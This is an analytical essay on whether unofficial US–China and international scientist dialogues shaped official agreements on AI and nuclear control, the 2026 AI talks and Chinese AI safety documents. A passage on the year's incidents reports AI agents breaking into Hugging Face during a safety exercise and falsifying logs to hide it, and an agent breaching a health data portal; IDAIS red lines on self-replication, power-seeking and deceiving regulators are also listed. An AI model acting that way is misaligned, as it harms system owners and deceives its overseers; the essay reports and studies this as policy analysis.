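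The timing is evidence against the dialogue having persuaded Beijing. The dialogue ran from October 2019 to November 2023 without a statement from Beijing, and the statement came a year after the presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. By spring 2024 the two teams agreed on the principle, yet Beijing turned it down in Geneva and did not sign in Seoul. A ministry can take many months to adopt an outside idea, so the delay does not rule out the dialogue's influence. But something else probably changed between September and November.

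### Pressure from Washington

Sullivan gave the official account of the negotiation twice. At his briefing in Lima, which the White House transcribed, a reporter pointed out that China had declined to sign in Seoul and asked how its stance had changed. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak to Beijing's decision-making. When another reporter asked whether the Chinese position had moved, he said that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside but had it now, and left the journalists "to fill in the gaps".

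Sullivan gave more detail fourteen months later in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), writing that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. He said the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. He called Track II talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments, and did not connect them with the Lima statement.

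Sullivan has an obvious interest in presenting the statement as the result of his own work, but other evidence supports the main steps he describes. Reporters wrote in November 2023 that he would keep talking with Wang, and American officials repeated the request in public the next spring. His account also explains why Beijing hesitated, which the organisers' accounts do not.

Pressure alone does not explain why China agreed in November and not in May, when it heard much the same argument in Geneva. The public record shows no American concession in return, but it does show that Beijing at least partly met another American request that autumn. In May 2024 Washington was seeking a system for giving notice of missile tests, Asia Financial reported, citing the news site Semafor. In September China notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, according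 to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

A general decision in Beijing to stabilize nuclear relations could explain both the notice and the Lima clause, while a dialogue about AI could hardly explain the notice. This inference rests on timing, though, and China had its own reasons to warn other nuclear powers that a test missile was not an attack.

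### A cheap gesture at a last meeting

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima. Donald Trump had won the US election, and Xi told Biden that China was ready to work with the new administration and wanted a smooth transition, according to DW's *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024). WUTC's public radio report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China was making the statement for the first time just as Biden was about to leave office.

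China probably gave up little militarily by making the promise. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. China says it keeps its nuclear command highly centralised under the Central Military Commission and would never use nuclear weapons first. A country with that doctrine has less need for a machine that can launch in seconds, although not all of China's neighbours and rivals fully believe the doctrine. The promise is not binding and includes no way to check compliance. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center argues that three nuclear powers are racing to build AI into their nuclear infrastructure, and that none has agreed on what meaningful human control requires in practice.

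Before Woodside, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that such a pledge was "the lowest-hanging fruit". If so, it is puzzling that Beijing took another year to agree. Sullivan's answer is that with China there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit. It is also possible that agreeing was no easier than before but had become more useful to Beijing. By November 2024, Beijing could give Biden a final achievement and show the incoming administration that it was a reasonable partner. The gesture also carried more weight because Washington had spent a year asking for it.

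The official negotiation explains why a sentence was ready, and the last meeting explains why Xi approved it then. These explanations don't require any influence from the scholars, but they don't rule it out.

Comparisons with other countries provide limited evidence of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's influence. France and Britain accepted the principle of human control without taking part in the dialogue, so participation was not necessary. Russia had opposed similar language and did not take part either, but it was at war in Ukraine and had no comparable negotiation with Washington. Any of these differences could explain its refusal.

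### What Chinese sources add

None of the Chinese government texts on Lima explains why Beijing agreed to the statement. The closest is a passage in the white paper of November 2025, in which Beijing rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by blocs of countries and insists on a central role for the UN. The passage covers emerging technology as a whole and does not mention Seoul, but it is consistent with Beijing declining to sign a text from a summit organised by others while agreeing to a similar principle between two presidents.

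Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China wanted to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for military AI and often resisted the word "responsible" as politically charged. Beijing has since used the word, however, when describing what the presidents agreed.

China's report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Foreign Ministry published in April 2026, repeats the Lima principle. It also includes the two commitments missing from the Chinese readouts, on the risks of AI systems and on prudent military use. Its description matches the American readout closely enough to suggest that both governments worked from an agreed text in 2024 and that Beijing published only part of it at the time.

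The restatement is limited. The ministry presented the promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a separate Chinese commitment, but on human control it only reported what the two heads of state had affirmed. The white paper had discussed both nuclear command and military AI but left out the Lima clause, requiring only that "all relevant weapons systems" be under human control.

China brought up the clause again 17 months later, with Trump in office, which is some evidence that it sees lasting value in the principle and did not agree to it only as a parting gesture to Biden. But restating it was easy, and governments reporting on disarmament tend to include everything that reflects well on them. The ministry placed the Lima agreement among statements with Russia on strategic stability, which suggests that it regards the clause mainly as nuclear diplomacy between great powers.

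Chinese officials sometimes acknowledge unofficial work. The 2026 report counts five Track 2 dialogues with the United States on nuclear security, and the white paper credits Chinese scientists and their foreign colleagues with a set of biosecurity guidelines. Neither document links unofficial talks to the Lima statement. This is only weak evidence against the dialogue's influence, since officials can more easily praise scientists for guidelines they wrote than for a decision by Xi.

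### An estimate with illustrative numbers

A calculation with Bayes's rule shows how little the public evidence can settle. It starts with a 20% prior probability that Beijing would not have agreed in Lima without the dialogue. All the numbers are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Claim afterwards |
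|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue discussed nuclear weapons and AI | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| China did not sign in Seoul in September | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 17% |
| The organisers credited the dialogue | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 20% |

If the dialogue influenced the statement, its scholars almost certainly discussed nuclear weapons, but they would probably have done so anyway in five years of talks on AI and national security. The missing signature weakens the case for influence because the scholars had already agreed by spring, and any influence they had might have shown by September. The refusal in Geneva in May does not have its own row because both refusals probably came from the same policy, and counting them twice would exaggerate their weight. The organisers would probably have mentioned Lima whether or not they had caused the agreement there, since they had worked on the problem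 for five years and their funder was at the same event.

Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by the three ratios gives odds of about 0.254, which raises the probability from 20% to 20.3%. A starting probability of 50% would also barely change. The claim of influence may still be true, but these facts alone don't justify confidence in it.

The September figure is the least certain. If Beijing objected only to the forum, it would have refused to sign whether or not the scholars had persuaded it, so the ratio for that row would be 1 and the claim's final probability would be about 28%. The scholars could still have made a smaller contribution, such as making the principle familiar to officials who would have accepted it eventually.

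### Documents that would move it

A single document could change the estimate far more than all the public evidence. The next table starts from the 20.3% above and adds one piece of new evidence at a time, again with illustrative numbers.

| Document | Probability of finding it if the claim is true | If it is false | Claim after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese briefing note from autumn 2024 that gives the dialogue as a reason to accept the clause | 0.30 | 0.01 | 88% |
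| Notes from an early round in which Chinese participants resist the principle they later accept | 0.50 | 0.25 | 34% |
| A Chinese plan from 2023 to save the concession for a meeting between the presidents | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2% |

The briefing note is the most important missing document, because it would connect the dialogue to a decision inside the Chinese government. It would have to predate the Lima meeting, since a later note might only repeat the organisers' claim. If historians searched the complete files and found no such note, the probability that the claim is true would fall only to about 15%, because Chinese officials might have passed the idea on in conversation.

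Notes of Sullivan's talks with Wang would also help, particularly if they recorded what Wang said when he first accepted the sentence. He might have mentioned advice from Chinese experts, asked for something in return, or said only that Xi had approved. American archives may release their notes before Chinese archives do, but the American notes would record only what Beijing chose to tell Washington.

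Notes from the early rounds would change the estimate less, but people outside government could produce them, along with the memos the teams exchanged beforehand. If the Chinese team had already insisted on human control of nuclear launches in a 2019 memo, the dialogue did not persuade the team of the principle, and the organisers would have to argue that it helped the team persuade its government. If the team resisted at first and gave way after a particular exercise, there would be evidence of a changed mind, as there is for Millionshchikov, but it would still be unclear whether the change had reached Xi.

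## The agenda of official US–China talks on AI

The Lima agreement came from a meeting between presidents. The two governments have also held talks specifically on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Unofficial meetings could have helped bring about these talks or suggested topics for them. The evidence for both is weak, but it is somewhat stronger for the topics.

### One meeting in Geneva

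On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI, four years after the first Brookings–Tsinghua round. The organisers of that dialogue had kept their work quiet partly to help the governments agree to such talks, so if they succeeded, a participant probably persuaded an official in person, though no public record shows this. The presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI that autumn. ChatGPT had been out for nearly a year, the British government had held its AI summit two weeks earlier, and the US government was already seeking a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons from the other nuclear powers.

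Little is public about what the diplomats discussed in Geneva. Sun Chenghao's chapter in Xiao and colleagues lists the topics as the risks of AI technologies, global governance mechanisms and issues of mutual concern, which are broad enough to cover almost any proposal. The Brookings commentary from the weeks before was much more specific. It proposed that the governments discuss attacks on dams and water treatment systems, the labelling of AI-generated media, and which channels to use to clarify their intentions when a deepfake from one country spread in the other. Sun's summary doesn't show whether the diplomats discussed any of this. The one specific item on the public record is human control of nuclear weapons, which had been American policy since 2022.

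Sun called the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step" and wrote that it made AI a standing item between the two governments. But there was no second meeting while Biden was in office.

### Ideas that governments can disown

Two American members of the dialogue, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, explained what they think it is for in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from a United Nations conference released on 1 July. Edelman had worked on technology and foreign policy in government, and Hass had handled China policy there.

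Edelman said officials don't have time to hold 100 hours of dialogue or write a 50-page study on every issue, so they rely on outside experts to look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. Because the experts represent neither government, both governments have "total deniability" and can pick up some of the ideas or walk away. He compared this with a UN expert group on cybersecurity that he took part in for years, whose conclusions governments were also free to ignore.

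His account is plausible, but if it is right, influence is hard to detect, because a government that can disown an idea can also adopt it without crediting its source. Edelman said that Track II could never claim more access than official diplomacy, and he hoped that it contributed ideas that would otherwise be missing.

Hass then described the Geneva talks as "shambolic". He thought both governments were diplomatically unprepared and arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for over four years, and its organisers had published their list of subjects. If the scholars had helped the governments agree on what to discuss, they should have arrived better prepared.

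Hass has been closely involved in the dialogue, so he had little reason to draw attention to its limits. But he was out of government in 2024 and was probably relying on others' accounts. A mismatch could also have arisen because the dialogue had influenced only one of the two governments. Suppose, for illustration, that such a mismatch was 30% likely if the dialogue had shaped the agenda and 60% likely if it had not. An analyst who initially gave the claim of influence a 20% chance would then lower it to about 11%.

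### Starting again in 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both governments said they would continue to pursue cooperation on AI, according to Sun. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed in Beijing to launch official talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American reason on CNBC, saying he wanted a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said only that the two major AI powers should work together so that the technology served human progress.

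The talks began in September within the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described them as the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, both economic officials, led the two sides, and the negotiators met in New York (Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* carries the state broadcaster's account). Fu Ying and Colin Kahl, the participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with the best-known government careers, came from a foreign ministry and a defence department. Their contacts may therefore have been less useful here, although outsiders can't be sure whom they know.

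The venue also differed from one Tsinghua scholar's recommendation. In May, Sun told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The governments instead included AI in their trade consultations, though they may still have discussed chips in other sessions.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the presidents announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, and places the next round in November. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit Bessent said the two sides were discussing a formal way to communicate about dangers, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The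 White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would trigger it.

Hass had pointed out in July that the presidents expected to meet again in September, so they would want some progress to show by then. That deadline alone could explain the timing of the channel.

Officials gave further reasons in the autumn. In October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said the countries had to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of these reported remarks credits unofficial talks.

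It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese news site udn then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the 27th and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. That report is the only source for the date. Caixin's 24 November opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still treated the talks as upcoming.

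The November agenda is therefore known only from what people said beforehand. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and to discuss keeping human judgement in charge. China's public summary did not list these subjects, EconoTimes noted. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three practical directions in a commentary that appears as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*:

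- common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, beginning with what counts as a "major risk"
- rules for reporting incidents, including which ones, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report
- a place for AI governance in wider international exchanges, with more countries taking part.

The writer had spoken to leading participants in US–China Track II talks and to people on the Chinese negotiating side, so the commentary may be a sign of unofficial ideas reaching an official agenda. But it does not attribute the three directions to any of these people, and they could have come from the scholars, the negotiators or the writer.

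### Which subjects the scholars raised first

The next table compares dated proposals by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with public accounts of official positions. "None" means these accounts don't mention the subject as part of the US–China talks, though diplomats may have discussed it in private. Xiao Qian's essay appeared in the Tsinghua collection of June 2026, but she wrote it before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

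| Subject | Unofficial proposal | Official statement | Public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of military AI | Brookings, spring 2024 | US declaration, February 2023 | Official |
| Global governance of AI | Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Geneva talks, May 2024 | Official |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | Brookings, spring 2024 | Bessent, September 2026 | Unofficial |
| Channel for major AI incidents | Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Unofficial |
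| Testing of advanced models | Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Bessent, November 2026 | Unofficial |
| Help with making pathogens | Brookings, spring 2024 | None | Unofficial only |
| Deepfakes | Brookings, spring 2024 | None | Unofficial only |
| AI and employment | Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | None | Unofficial only |
| The name "super intelligence" | None | White House, September 2026 | Official only |

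Scholars are most likely to have influenced the agenda on the three subjects they raised first, but none of these was new. Both countries had already endorsed the declaration from the 2023 British summit, which named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern and called for safety testing. Governments had used direct lines to prevent misunderstandings during the Cold War. Officials on both sides had probably heard of all three subjects before the scholars proposed them for US–China talks.

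Deepfakes and pathogens are more informative, because the scholars proposed both in 2024 and neither appears in the public official accounts of 2026. Pathogens may be too sensitive to announce. Edelman said Chinese interlocutors had expressed concern to him about AI and biology, but he wondered whether Trump and Xi could discuss it.

Xiao's essay made four proposals: more expert dialogues, better channels for major incidents, joint discussions of testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability. Two had clear official counterparts by November, for a score of 50%. Sun proposed non-military cooperation in four broad areas: cross-border risks, the economic effects of AI, its use for problems such as climate change, and ethics and law. Only the first has a clear counterpart, for a score of 25%. Both scores depend on how strictly one reads the official texts. A dialogue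 about "risks and benefits" could include climate forecasting, and a generous reader might give Sun 100%.

The scholars' glossary is a better test because its contents are more distinctive. Its first six terms were:

- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction

No public official document sets out the two countries' definitions of these terms side by side, as the glossary did. Such a document would suggest the glossary's influence, because the method is unusual. In September 2026 the governments used different names for the subject of their talks. The White House said the presidents had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry kept the older term and said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yuyuan Tantian's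 wish to define "major risk" and "serious loss of control" also suggests that the officials had no agreed definitions for incidents. The first six glossary terms would not have helped much, because they mostly concern weapons.

Military AI reappeared in public accounts of the talks in November. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two governments did not include this agreement in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua reported that Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*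 (2026).

Sun had proposed extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and thought unofficial talks could begin to identify them. If Bessent's account is right, the presidents went further within months, apparently without waiting for those weapons to be defined. Beijing had already required human control of all relevant weapons systems in a November 2025 white paper. The scholars may have made the idea more familiar, but officials in both countries had published versions of it before Sun did.

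### What the year's AI incidents explain

The strongest rival explanation for the 2026 agenda is that AI systems frightened both governments. In the spring, the American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Bessent said the May agreement was meant to keep models away from non-state actors, which closely matches that concern. It also matches the warning about terrorists and criminals using AI that the IDAIS scientists had published in London a month earlier. The IDAIS statement and the May agreement may both have been responses to the same advances in AI.

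VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that breach happened in June and reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

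These incidents came too late to explain the decision in May to hold talks, but they can explain how the agenda changed afterwards. In his reported remarks in May, Bessent spoke of non-state actors. Before the September summit, he also spoke of uncontrolled agents. Chinese and American scholars had been discussing loss of control before May, so officials could have taken the subject from them then. It appeared in Bessent's remarks only after agents had escaped control, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the scholars did. The evidence is indirect, because he named a type of danger and not a particular attack. Analysts and reporters at VOA connected Hugging Face with the incident channel, but no official is on record doing so.

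The strongest evidence for the dialogue's influence is the reason governments would need the channel. In her essay, Xiao warned that one country might mistake another's system failure for a deliberate attack, and the teams' war games had included accidents whose origin nobody could identify. Bessent's wish to avoid misunderstandings is a more general version of the same concern. But avoiding misunderstandings is also the traditional reason for a crisis hotline, and someone who had never heard of the dialogue could easily have thought of it after the Hugging Face attack.

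The incidents could have made officials look for a remedy, and the scholars already had one. The dialogue's contribution might still be small. Suppose that, without the dialogue, the incidents and the summit deadline would have given an incident channel a 60% chance of being set up by September, and that the dialogue raised this to 70%. If the dialogue could not have prevented a channel, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that a channel set up by then depended on it.

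The channel's details, once known, will allow a better test of whether the scientist dialogues influenced it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wanted alerts about nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

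The analysts made these suggestions publicly before the governments had announced any thresholds. If a later official rule included the same unusual details, that would be better evidence of outside influence than the existence of a channel alone. The influence would not necessarily have come through the Track II dialogue, since analysts can also influence officials by talking to a reporter.

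## Dialogue ideas in China's official AI safety documents

The official US–China talks have produced few public documents, but China has published many on its own AI safety policy, from a 2017 State Council plan to standards still in draft. An analyst can use them to date the ideas they contain. The IDAIS scientists have put four ideas to governments: that people might lose control of AI, that some capabilities should be off limits, that developers should test systems before releasing them, and that governments should prepare for emergencies. If Beijing took one of these ideas from IDAIS, that idea should not appear in official Chinese texts from before 18 October 2023, when the scientists first met.

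Matching terms between the dialogues and official documents takes some care because Chinese has one word, 安全 (anquan), for both "safety" and "security". *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, notes that a Chinese government think tank published a framework for AI 安全 in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape. An official who writes about 安全 may mean hacking, politically unwelcome chatbot answers, or a system that nobody can switch off.

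### Human control and loss of control

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for AI, translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for keeping AI development 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") and for research on 机器人异化 ("robot alienation"), a phrase that suggests machines turning against people. In June 2019 a government expert committee made "safe and controllable" one of its eight governance principles.

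The same committee went further in September 2021 with a set of ethical norms. The Science and Technology Ministry's Chinese text gives people the right to stop an AI system at any time and includes the words 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI is always under human control"). CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the norms do not specify enforcement or punishments.

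There is no public evidence that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue influenced the 2021 sentence, though it is possible, since the dialogue had been running for almost two years by then. The dialogue was about military AI, and the general idea of controllable AI was official policy before its first round.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on the morning of 18 October 2023, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The IDAIS scientists also began their meeting at Ditchley on 18 October, and their statement came out on 31 October, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The ministry's text of the initiative, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023),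 repeats the 2021 sentence on human control, so IDAIS cannot have supplied that sentence.

In these early texts, though, control is a responsibility developers have to the public, while the scientists worried that a capable enough system might stop people from controlling it. In September 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, listed that danger separately in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The future risks it lists include AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power, and trying to take control from people.

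Self-replication and power-seeking were both on the list of red lines that IDAIS had published in Beijing six months earlier, and this is the closest match between an IDAIS statement and an official Chinese text. But the Beijing list does not mention self-awareness. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety research and takes part in international dialogues, reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that Chinese researchers were already working on ways to test language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Someone who had read that research could have written the official passage without having heard of IDAIS.

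The idea of losing control of AI also appeared in the press. In August 2023, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, sent its readers a digest of foreign commentary that began with a Politico article. The digest used the word 失控 ("loss of control") for the fear, described in the article, that AI could escape its makers' control. That November, China also signed the Bletchley summit declaration, which mentions unintended problems of control.

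Loss of control has since become a common term in official documents. In January 2025 TC260 listed it among the subjects for future standards, and that September the committee added 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control") to the governing principles in its revised framework.

### Testing before release

Testing has the longest official history of the four ideas. The 2017 plan called for safety certification (安全认证) and testing platforms serving many fields. Article 18 of the 2021 norms calls for evaluation before use (使用前). In July 2023, China's regulation on generative AI required providers to assess their systems, and in October the Global AI Governance Initiative proposed a testing and assessment system based on risk levels (风险等级测试评估体系).

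These tests mostly checked for politically sensitive content. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains that the 2023 regulation focused on keeping such content out of a chatbot's answers. A model could pass such a test and still explain how to make a pathogen.

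The scientists added a burden of proof. At Ditchley, IDAIS (2023) had called for registration, third-party audits and immediate shutdown of unsafe systems. In Beijing, the scientists wrote that developers should have to show convincingly, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the red lines. The Venice statement of September 2024 calls for developers to show this to the authorities of their own country. No Chinese regulation is known to place that burden of proof on developers.

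The nearest thing to a dialogue idea in these documents is a voluntary pledge. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed safety commitments from an industry alliance that works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that they promised to fund safety teams and to test their models, partly by having people try to break them. The think tank behind the alliance asked the companies to send details by 15 March 2025 and offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk policies as references. The foreign models it named were therefore company policies, not dialogues. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Singer and his co-authors in AI Frontiers, found the pledge very close to the one that developers had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the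 Chinese pledge in July 2025.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a commitment to strengthen 风险监测评估 ("risk monitoring and assessment") for AI. It does not specify which risks to look for.

### Emergencies

The State Council's 2017 plan called for an early-warning mechanism for AI safety and solutions for 突发事件 ("emergencies") in complex settings. The 2021 norms repeat the call for early warning, and Article 17 directs suppliers to develop 应急机制 ("emergency mechanisms") and be ready to help people intervene in a system. That instruction covers products and does not ask the state to prepare for an AI disaster.

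*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' report on the Venice meeting, lists emergency preparedness first among the IDAIS scientists' three proposals, on the ground that serious risks may emerge at any time. The scientists published the Venice statement on 8 September 2024, and TC260 released its framework the next day. The framework already included provisions on emergency response, so Venice had no part in them.

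Three later texts are harder to rule out by date.

- On 25 February 2025 the government published a revised National Emergency Response Plan, its first since 2005. According to Concordia AI, AI safety appears there among the risks that officials must monitor, next to animal epidemics, cybersecurity and unusual movements in finance.
- On 28 February the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public safety. Xi included AI and called for prevention in advance.
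- In April the Politburo held a session on AI itself. The official summary calls for 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系, or, as Singer and colleagues translate it, "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response".

All three came within eight months of Venice, but the Party had already set the direction in July 2024, two months before Venice. That month its Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy for several years, adopted a decision whose public safety goals include 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system"). Concordia AI reads the emergency plan as one more step in carrying out that decision, and the dates support this.

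It is not obvious what the Party meant by 安全 in the decision. Singer and colleagues found that the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the People's Daily, wanted research on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. An emergency office could follow the 2025 plan by preparing for either a rogue AI system or a large data leak.

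### The Beijing meeting and its red lines

The only IDAIS meeting that could have influenced the Third Plenum decision or the first TC260 framework through an extended period of drafting is the one in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. (Ditchley came earlier, but its statement was more general and it took place in England.) The Beijing Academy of AI, a laboratory with state backing, was co-host. Twenty-four experts signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five limits:

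- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
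- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit. They wanted governments and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Chinese title is milder than the English one. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes that it translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and does not mention red lines.

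Senior Chinese officials attended a session on the second day, along with company heads including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* cites a press report that described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. Neither account mentions any promises by the officials.

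Officials who meet three Turing Award winners are likely to be gracious. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they seem enthusiastic if the meeting will affect policy, and an 85% chance if it won't. Seeing enthusiasm would then raise a 20% estimate that the meeting will affect policy to about 22%.

On 16 March 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a 96-article draft of a national AI law. It would require registration of "critical AI systems", which could include foundation models above a certain amount of computing power. The registration requirement closely resembles what IDAIS had asked for five days earlier, but the scholars must have been drafting for months, so registration was already under discussion in China. The proposal has not become law in that form. In March 2025 the national legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

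On 24 March Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley, spoke about AI governance at a forum in Beijing. He acknowledged that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech. Two signatories went further at the same forum and in the press that month. Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance and advises the State Council, called for international rules on 底线 ("bottom lines") to prevent loss of control. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, urged cooperation to keep AI from crossing red lines and said 10 or 15% of research spending should go to safety.

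Concordia AI thought these were probably the strongest public statements either man had made. They are only modest evidence that the meeting changed minds, because Xue had chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 sentence on human control, and Zhang asked for less than half of the share he had just signed up to. The meeting may have made them more willing to speak. Among the industry signatories, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance had not expressed much concern about such risks before, so their signatures are some evidence of a change, though signing committed their companies to nothing.

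No Chinese government text is known to have adopted the five red lines as prohibitions. TC260 treats replication and power seeking as risks rather than banning them. The weapons line partly restates treaties that China joined long ago. The chair's statement from Shanghai in July 2026 comes close to the subject of the cyberattack line but does not limit what anyone may build. The phrase "red line" in an official document would be weak evidence of the dialogues' influence, since Chinese officials have long used it for limits that protect farmland and nature reserves.

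| Idea | Official before IDAIS | New since October 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2021: AI "always under human control" | 2024: AI that seeks power and takes control, as a named risk | Human control was already official; the named danger is first official after the dialogues |
| Testing before release | 2017: testing platforms and certification; 2021: evaluation "before use" | Voluntary company pledges; standards in draft | Already official; the burden of proof never adopted |
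| Emergency preparedness | 2017: early warning; 2021: emergency mechanisms | 2025: AI in the National Emergency Response Plan | Already official; a national plan came after the dialogues |
| Red lines | None for AI | Some of the same behaviours listed as risks | Never adopted as prohibitions |

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The best evidence that IDAIS wording spread is in a document from just outside the government. In February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders call China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people, read hundreds of Chinese sources, and reprinted a document from the launch in Chinese and English.

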